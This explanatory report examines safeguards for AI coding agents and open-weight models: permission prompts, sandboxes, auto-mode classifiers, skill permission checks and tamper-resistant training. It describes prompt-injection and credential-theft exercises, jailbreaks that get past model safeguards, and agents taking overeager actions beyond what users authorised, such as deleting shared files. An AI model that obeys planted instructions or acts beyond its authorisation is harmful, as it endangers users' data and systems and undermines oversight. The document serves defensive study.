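The best evidence comes from coding agents, because developers use them for ordinary work and can switch off many of their safety checks. The companies that make the agents can count how often developers do this. Anthropic has published the most data, about its agent Claude Code.

### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed files, ran shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or used the network. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In May, Anthropic had put the figure at about 93%. Its *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users showed signs of fatigue within weeks.

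A careful reader would approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for whole tasks. Some of them probably saw no danger and just wanted a better plan. Still, people seem more willing to think about one large decision than about dozens of small ones.

By August 2026, 62% of users had turned off at least some permission prompts, either by using bypass mode, which turns off nearly all of them, or by clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes people who exempted only one command. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is a better guide to how often people work without prompts. But a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions, and some sessions may have run inside a virtual machine that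 limited any damage.

Exemptions can also be very broad. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python. An agent can do almost anything with a Python script, so such a rule leaves almost no check on it.

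### What practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a subsequent survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, read nothing and shipped the code once it passed a test.

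People pay more attention when they can see a risk. About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Most said they would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%). But 82.2% were more willing to approve a request if the agent was in an isolated environment.

Some developers supervise the agent in other ways. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52.3% check the result at the end. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the developer notices the problem in time, and checking the result afterwards can't undo damage such as a deleted database.

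Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and more than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Respondents described their own behaviour, which probably makes them sound more careful than they are. The study is therefore better evidence of how developers think about permissions than of how often they check them. Salerno and colleagues also warn toolmakers not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a lasting preference, because users also click it when they are tired.

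### A sandbox asks fewer questions

A sandbox sets limits in advance, so the user doesn't have to judge every command. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to enforce these limits. A command can change files in the project folder but not elsewhere, and its network traffic has to pass through a separate program that allows connections only to approved addresses. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. Commands run without a permission prompt unless they need to go outside these limits.

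Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. For a developer who spends 17 minutes a day on prompts, that would leave less than three. The sandbox also adds protection, so developers have two reasons to keep it on. However, the figure comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects may suit the sandbox unusually well, and it doesn't measure how many other users turn the sandbox on.

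A sandbox's limits work whether the agent has made a mistake or an attacker has misled it. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that included stealing the colleague's credentials. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request is little help against this attack, because the user did request the theft. A sandbox can stop it if the credentials are out of the agent's reach and connections to unfamiliar addresses are blocked.

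But a sandbox doesn't check whether an action is sensible, so it will let an agent delete the wrong file inside the project folder. And an agent that has to update a live website needs network access, so someone must decide how much to allow for that job. Each permission that lets the agent do more also reduces the protection the sandbox provides.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode handles these cases by judging individual actions. A classifier takes over most of the approvals that the user used to give. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

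| Tier | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tools and the user's own narrow exemptions | Reading and searching files | The action goes ahead |
| Changes to files inside the project | Editing source code | The action goes ahead, because the developer can review and undo it |
| Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | The classifier checks it |

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second runs only on actions the filter flags, and reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check adds little to the cost.

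The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages. This makes it harder for those explanations, or hostile text on a web page, to mislead the classifier. A separate scan checks whatever the agent reads for hostile instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

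Anthropic measured how often each version of the check went wrong:

| Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to clean up.

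### The price of fewer interruptions

Suppose the classifier checks 200 harmless actions a day. With a false-positive rate of 8.5%, the fast filter would wrongly block 17 of them, and each would interrupt the developer if blocks went to them for review. At 0.4%, the full system would wrongly block fewer than one a day, or about four in a working week. Most of these blocks don't directly interrupt the developer, because the agent tries again, but they still add up in long sessions. Claude Code would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the fast filter alone, compared with 5,000 with the full system.

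The full system also misses more dangerous actions, letting through about nine of the 52 real cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change may not mean to let it overwrite the project's history.

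If an agent attempted ten overeager actions in a year of 250 working days, the second stage would save the developer about 4,050 wrong blocks but let about one more dangerous action through. If each block took ten seconds of the developer's time at $90 an hour, the saving would be about $1,000. That would be worth it if the extra action deleted an afternoon's work, but not if it destroyed a customer database. The calculation also assumes that a developer asked 17 questions a day would answer them correctly.

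### People against the classifier

Anthropic tested that assumption by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

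The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It missed only six that the testers stopped, so using both would have stopped 943.

Testers also became less alert as they went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would reach 50 halfway through the day, so extra prompts may weaken the protection that the earlier ones gave.

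The experiment probably understates how carefully people check an agent's actions in their own work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and someone who recognises the name of a live database may read more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But an independent experiment supports the same conclusion. Salerno and colleagues report that Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, and that the participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

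The classifier missed 11% of the commands in the tester study and 17% of the 52 real cases. The real commands were probably harder to catch because they could look like something the user had asked for, while the testers' commands were obviously dangerous. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks designed to get past auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These rates don't measure how many dangerous actions get through in a typical week, which also depends on how often an agent attempts one.

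Anthropic also looked for signs of harm in ordinary use. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because developers chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes important changes to live systems. Switching to auto mode could reduce protection for someone who reads every command carefully, but it adds a lot for someone who was using bypass mode.

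### Free checks and default settings

Customers at first paid for the computing each check uses. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for the checks in Claude Code on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The charges were small, but removing them gives developers one less reason to switch the safeguard off.

A week later, auto mode began to replace manual approval as the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan. Developers who had already chosen another default kept it, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

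A default matters because many people never change it. Developers who would have left the prompts on now get the classifier automatically, and those who would have switched to bypass mode have less reason to. Developers may also stick with whichever mode they start in, as players did in Redmiles and colleagues' bank-account game.

The new default also affects some developers who had already weakened the prompts. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any exemptions broad enough to let the agent run any command, so those commands go to the classifier. The exemptions return when the user leaves auto mode. In manual mode, a prompt for a shell command can now offer to approve it and switch to auto mode. This lets developers who are tired of clicking avoid most prompts and still have a check on the agent's commands.

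We don't yet know how well this works. Anthropic's figures on bypass mode predate the change. A fair test would measure how many people still use auto mode several months later. It would also help to know how many of them had previously used bypass mode and how many had read every prompt.

Companies can set their own defaults too. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because permission prompts were making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks altogether. The classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

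Anthropic also reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Auto mode may not be the cause, since the developers who choose it may be those who like to leave agents running and already submitted more pull requests. Developers might also be splitting the same amount of work into more pull requests. A company could test whether auto mode caused the increase by randomly choosing which teams get it first and comparing how much finished, working software each team produces.

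### Which checks work without a provider?

A developer who moves to a fully local model can keep using the sandbox, because it relies on the operating system and Anthropic has published its code for use with other agents. In May, the independent software developer Simon Willison judged the sandbox mature enough for a proper trial (Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*).

Auto mode is harder to move to a local setup because its classifier is one of Anthropic's models and runs on the company's servers or through a cloud provider. The scan for hostile instructions also runs on a server. If a session uses a model that auto mode doesn't support, Claude Code starts with manual prompts, the check that people handle worst. An offline developer needs another classifier or a different kind of check.

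The basic design doesn't depend on Anthropic's models, though. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several ways of approving an agent's commands, including Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open-weight safety model that the researchers ran locally. At one byte per parameter, an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 GB, a quarter of the memory on a 32 GB gaming card. Even without a fee, running the check may therefore leave a local user with a smaller or slower main model.

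Local users may also need a separate safety check more than users of hosted models do. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried to hijack coding agents with hostile instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each. Against Anthropic's latest models, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, so auto mode could prevent few additional attacks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. The test didn't cover open-weight models, but it suggests that a separate check helps most when the model is easier to mislead.

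### Two safety layers for local agents

AgentWall, an open-source program, checks each action an agent proposes against written rules instead of using a second model (Aravind, 2026). It sits between the agent and its tools, and it allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. For example, it might allow the agent to read project files, block access to stored passwords and ask before deleting something. It also records every decision. It works with several orchestrators, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant.

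In Aravind's test, a rule-based decision took 0.198 milliseconds on average, so 200 decisions would add about 0.04 seconds to a working day. AgentWall made the expected decision in 13 of 14 test cases. In the remaining case, it blocked a deletion when it should have asked the user.

AgentWall's author chose the 14 test cases, which are too few to show how the program would perform in real work. The mix of cases was also nothing like a normal day's, so one wrong block in 14, or about 7%, wouldn't predict 14 interruptions in 200 actions. Rules also can't consider what the user wanted. Deleting a folder may be right in one task and disastrous in another, so AgentWall has to ask about many such actions, and the user may approve them without reading the requests.

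*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower risk. Many agents can load "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that other people have written, and a malicious skill can make an agent act against its user. SkillGuard requires each skill to list the permissions it needs, much as a phone app does, and blocks actions that go beyond the list. Before a shell command runs, a small agent works out which permissions the command would use.

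Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills with three coding agents. They made two malicious versions of each skill, one with a disguised attack and one with an obvious attack. Across all three agents, SkillGuard reduced the success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% for disguised attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. The results differed greatly between agents:

| Agent and model | Successful attacks out of 100, without and with SkillGuard | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with SkillGuard | Change in average running time |
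|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67, 45 | 39, 39 (of 42) | +42% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 36, 10 | 40, 32 (of 41) | +92% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 5, 3 | 29, 29 (of 41) | −43% |

In runs that also contained a disguised attack, the agents completed 87.1% of legitimate tasks overall without SkillGuard and 80.6% with it. The entire loss came from Codex, which completed eight fewer tasks, a drop of one fifth, but also gained the most protection. A developer who rarely installs unfamiliar skills would notice the failed tasks long before the prevented attacks, and might well remove SkillGuard.

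Running time rose for two agents because they kept trying other routes after being blocked. It fell for Claude Code, which tended to stop. SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens on average, which means a higher bill with a hosted model and a longer wait with a local one. All three agents in the test used hosted models, so the delay on a home computer could be quite different.

More than half of the attacks that worked without SkillGuard still worked with it. A permission list can't show whether a permission is being used properly. The test also approved every permission on a skill's list automatically, whereas Pan and colleagues expect real users to refuse some suspicious requests. Given how the 1,053 testers behaved, users might not refuse many. Each skill also needs an accurate list, which the researchers wrote by hand.

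### OpenClaw's defaults

A safeguard that people have to find and install will mostly reach those who already worry about security. Everyone else gets the orchestrator's default settings. OpenClaw carries out requests that its owner sends through chat apps, on a computer the owner controls. According to its documentation, it starts with no sandbox and runs commands on the host computer without asking. Someone who never changes a setting therefore gets a classifier with Claude Code but no check on ordinary commands with OpenClaw.

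OpenClaw's *Security* calls the defaults conservative, and they are conservative about who can give the agent orders. On a normal installation, other computers can't connect to OpenClaw directly, and most chat channels give a stranger a pairing code instead of acting on the message. These settings offer much less protection when the agent misunderstands a reasonable order from its owner or reads a web page with hostile instructions.

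OpenClaw offers stricter settings, including a sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*, the sandbox runs an agent's commands in a container with no network connection and no access to the agent's usual working folder. This is safe, but many everyday tasks will fail until the owner grants more access. New users therefore have to choose between a default that rarely interrupts them and a sandbox that may block their first task.

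OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends a middle option for coding agents, which resembles Claude Code's auto mode. Commands on an approved list run immediately, and a reviewing model can allow most others, refuse them or ask a person. After three refusals in a row, a person decides. Users can turn this on with one setting and a restart, but there seem to be no published figures on how many do so or how often the reviewing model is wrong.

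The developers have a practical reason for avoiding approval prompts, since an unanswered prompt can stall a job overnight. According to OpenClaw's documentation, when OpenClaw runs OpenAI's Codex on the same machine, it turns off Codex's approval prompts by default because nobody may be around to answer them during an unattended job.

This is a good argument against asking a person about every command, but a weaker one against an automatic reviewer. When the reviewer refuses a command, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something safer without waking anyone. Only unclear cases need a person, and if OpenClaw can't reach one, it refuses the command by default, according to its *Exec approvals*. Some overnight jobs would still fail, and each review would use tokens or time on the owner's hardware. But if OpenClaw turned the reviewer on by default, owners who wanted no checks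 could still turn it off, and the rest would have some protection without having to look for it.

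## Can safeguards be built into models that anyone can download?

A local user can swap one orchestrator for another, along with its default settings, but can't run a model without its weights. A safeguard built into the weights therefore reaches everyone who downloads the model, including people who never check the settings. The developer has to get it right before release, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

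Developers can build safeguards into the weights in three ways, and can also ship a separate filter in the same download:

| Approach | What it does | Cost to an honest user | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Teach the model to decline certain requests | Some wrong refusals | Until someone modifies the weights, which takes little effort |
| Tamper-resistant training | Tries to make refusals survive later modification | Sometimes a much less capable model | Longer against weak attempts, but not against strong ones |
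| Training-data filtering | Keeps the model from learning dangerous facts | Missing knowledge in the filtered field | Through far more retraining, at least in small models |
| Bundled filter model | Checks requests and answers while the main model runs | Memory, delay and wrong refusals | Until the user stops running it |

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

Trained refusals are useful only if the model refuses the right things to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

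CAISI got a more mixed result in its July assessment. It wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But the model never refused in up to 300 turns on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack but include no stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than US ones.

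The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to stated intentions, which an attacker can leave out. Because of this leniency, honest users such as a security team get few wrong refusals on technical work and so have little reason to alter the model.

CAISI ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, while the US models had their providers' filters switched on, so the comparison is partly between a model and a whole service.

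GLM-5.3 doesn't seem to be better protected. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and the comparison is again with a hosted service. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at about $1,200. That might deter a petty scammer, but only until someone else pays it and shares the modified model.

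Some safeguards trained into a model protect the person running it, who then has a reason to keep them. One is resistance to hijacking. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with hostile instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of 31 public attacks succeeded. When an automated system kept improving the attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones.

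### The study of 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether refusals survive modification. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, led the work. The paper reports results for 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Other researchers had already trained five of these, all versions of a single Llama model, to resist modification.

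The team tried nine kinds of modification on the models. Some imitated ordinary customisation, in which a company trains a model further on its own harmless data, and the others deliberately attacked the safeguards. For each combination of model and modification, software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit excluded models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be of much help. An automated grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

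All 21 models had at least one serious weakness, with a worst score above 0.74. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without extra defences, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless customisation also weakened the safeguards, though less, so an honest company can lose part of a model's protection without meaning to or noticing.

The model families differed, so it is hard to say what helps. In the Qwen3 family, finished models, which had been through the developer's final training, were generally less harmful after modification than the raw versions. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, averaged 0.76 across the deliberate attacks, compared with 0.84 for its raw version. Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern, apparently because its finished models gave better answers to harmful requests while refusing about as often. Mistral's finished model already scored 0.64 before modification,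 so it had less protection to lose.

Four of the five specially trained Llama models held up hardly any better under deliberate attack than the ordinary version. The fifth, trained with a method called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before modification it answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but few honest users would choose this model when they could download the ordinary one for free.

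Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Against a deliberately weakened attack, one carefully tuned defence cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it did much less for a Llama model of the same size. Tamper-resistant training may therefore offer some protection against low-effort attacks, but developers can't rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

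The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* makes the models tested sound more powerful than they were. All 21 had 8 billion parameters or fewer, about a hundredth of GLM-5.2's size. Brief tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. However, the study didn't test any of the largest models.

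### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Most of these defences try to suppress something the model has already learned. A developer can instead remove harmful material from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. To keep the experiment safe, they measured the models' "proxy" knowledge, which is close to weapons research but fairly harmless in itself, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells.

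Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and let through the roughly 91% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small classifier could then select which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of documents there.

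The filtered models knew much less about the proxy topics. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities, which they measured with tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps (small updates to the weights). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. By comparison, Hossain and colleagues note that outside testers usually undo tamper-resistant training within several hundred steps, even when its inventors reported that it withstood thousands.

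Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. A company can therefore customise a filtered model for its own work with less risk of accidentally weakening its safeguard.

But 10,000 steps is still a modest amount of training. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost around $68 at the $2 per processor-hour implied by Vonk's figures. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training material to be the greater obstacle. The research material and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and they think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something comparable. Nobody has established how good the material would have to be.

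### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular scientific summary but not without it. When they put the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well on the questions. An orchestrator with web search could supply the same kind of text automatically, and the user wouldn't have to modify the weights.

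Adding another safeguard after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied a passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a web search can find the dangerous information, the user could have found it without the model. That limits the extra harm, though a model might still help someone understand what they found.

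The gap also reduces the burden on honest researchers. A programmer fixing a payment page would probably never notice that a model knew little about pathogens, but someone developing vaccines might. They could still get useful help by giving the model the relevant papers, though this would take more effort than asking a model that already knew the subject. The blocklist was deliberately broad and probably removed some ordinary biology too.

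Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering out training data about an entire field of science or engineering can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering out toxic text or examples of harmful compliance doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be abusive or comply with harmful requests without knowing any precise facts.

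Filtering is especially awkward for hacking, because a model needs to understand security flaws to fix them. Removing that knowledge would give honest programmers a worse coding assistant, and they could easily switch to another. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, which make up much of the documented harm so far.

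### Does filtering work in larger models?

The 2026 follow-ups are encouraging, but their models are smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which were less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual pieces of text instead of whole documents. They tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Rathi and Radford also expect that a developer could restore the missing material fairly efficiently, but that doing so would be expensive for an attacker. A developer might therefore publish the filtered version and offer the full one to approved researchers through a hosted service.

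In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, during training, also repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining on medical papers to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression can make a model worse at other text, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

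Some developers of biology models already filter their training data. Evo 2, which works with DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's training data excluded many viral proteins. Researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by retraining it on the missing genomes, so filtering isn't permanent protection in biology models either.

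These trends might not continue in much larger models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that learn more from each document will need more thorough filtering. A large model might also work out a missing fact from hints scattered through harmless text.

### Who would bother to restore the knowledge?

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can remove a safeguard and publish the result for everyone else. Hobbyists have a harmless reason to do this when models wrongly refuse requests. But very few hobbyists would miss detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens if a model lacked it, and even fewer would spend tens of thousands of dollars to restore it and give the result away.

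Filtering may therefore last partly because few people other than attackers want to undo it. A competent attacker who restored the removed knowledge might also keep the model private. Nobody has tested this by releasing a popular filtered model and tracking what people do with it.

In the developer's trade-off described earlier, filtering adds almost no friction or wrong refusals outside the filtered field. There is also no switch to turn off, so no reward or penalty is needed to keep filtering in place. But users can still choose another model. If one laboratory filters its data and a rival publishes an equally capable unfiltered model, someone planning an attack will use the rival's.

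### A filter in the same download

A download can include a separate filter, often called a guard model, that does the same job as a hosted service's input and output filters. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights can easily disable it, but they think it can still prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated misusers and give other developers a starting point for their own safeguards.

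The French company Mistral released one such filter, Shieldstral, in 2026. According to The Next Web, it checks text and images against rules written in plain language, and Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. A smaller filter leaves more memory for the main model. Because the rules are in plain language, a user should also be able to correct a rule that keeps causing wrong refusals without turning off the others.

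People have the most reason to keep a filter when someone else will be typing the requests. A school that runs a homework assistant on its own server doesn't want the assistant to tell pupils how to make explosives, and the pupils can't switch the filter off. For a programmer working alone, the same filter takes up memory and sometimes blocks legitimate work to stop requests the programmer would never make. Schools and businesses are therefore likely to keep bundled filters, while individuals are likely to remove them from personal computers unless the filters also protect the owner, for example by catching hostile instructions on a web page.

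Z.ai said it had added several protections to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Of these, only the training is certain to be in every downloaded copy.

### Testing the worst case before release

Since users can remove safeguards, a developer has to ask how dangerous the model would be without them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it at biological and cyber misuse, then compared it with other models (Wallace, Watkins et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

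The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to advance what was publicly available. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of these results.

This test is more useful than counting refusals because it measures what a capable attacker could get from the model. It has no downside for honest users and doesn't depend on anyone keeping a safeguard switched on. But it shows only what OpenAI's own staff managed in 2025, and someone may later find a better way to modify the model or connect it to a stronger orchestrator. Also, when each release is compared with models that are already available, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers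 review the total from time to time.

They also argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They sort models into three groups: those a developer can publish in full, those it should release gradually or with restrictions, and those it should hold back.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 is an example of a gradual release. Z.ai said it would use the two weeks before it published the weights to test and strengthen the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, and then other users got access through Z.ai's own service. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, told reporters that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a model's weights.

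Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the framework together, so neither its account of the delay nor the researcher's praise is independent. The framework says that Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, but it doesn't say what they found. Anthropic's tests of the released model suggest that its safeguards were still easy to get past after two weeks of work. Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence places almost no conditions on use.

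The delay could still have helped defenders who used the time to fix flaws. Commey's formula gives an organisation that needs three months on average to put protection in place about a 14% chance of finishing within two weeks, and one that needs a month on average a 37% chance. The selected partners probably gained the most, while a hospital or small company outside the programme would have had little to act on until the partners shared their findings.

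## Can websites, tools and cloud providers reward agents that carry safeguards?

A local model can answer questions offline, but an agent buying a train ticket needs a railway's website and a bank, and may need a rented server. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed using this dependence to encourage safeguards. A service could turn away agents without an identifier, a verifiable label that shows which agent it is and who is responsible for it. The label could link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's safety test results, its past incidents, the tools it can use and the people responsible for it. A bank could then refuse transfers from any agent whose card didn't meet its security standards.

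In the developer's calculation, this increases A, the reward for keeping a safeguard. In the invented example, the 100-question check needed to bring in another $15 a day to be worth keeping. Websites could make up that amount by turning away agents that lack the check. If the developer then had to spend ten minutes a day doing the refused errands by hand, at $90 an hour, keeping the check would save them $15 a day.

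Services can reward agents for carrying safeguards only if they can tell which agents have them. So far, they can check who sent a request far better than what software the sender runs.

### One purchase, from key to checkout

Suppose a local agent visits an online shop to buy a laptop charger. Every web request carries a name for the software that sent it, such as Chrome or ChatGPT-User, but anyone can type in any name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a way for the agent to prove its identity. Their proposal is a draft internet standard, and it works like this:

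1. The agent's owner creates two linked keys. The private key signs requests, and the public key lets anyone check the signatures.
2. The owner publishes the public key at a fixed web address, which becomes the agent's identifier. No authority has to issue it.
3. The agent signs each request and includes that address and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours away.
4. The shop fetches the public key from the address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits.

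A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. The shop can then recognise the same agent next time and either give it more freedom or block it. But as Meunier and Major point out, the signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the purchase. A thief who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse it at the same shop until it expires.

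In two other schemes, a company also vouches for the agent. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, gives some agents "Verified" status. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, these agents must identify themselves honestly, keep to reasonable request rates and obey the rules for bots in each site's robots.txt file. Cloudflare can remove a service that breaks these rules or leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched.

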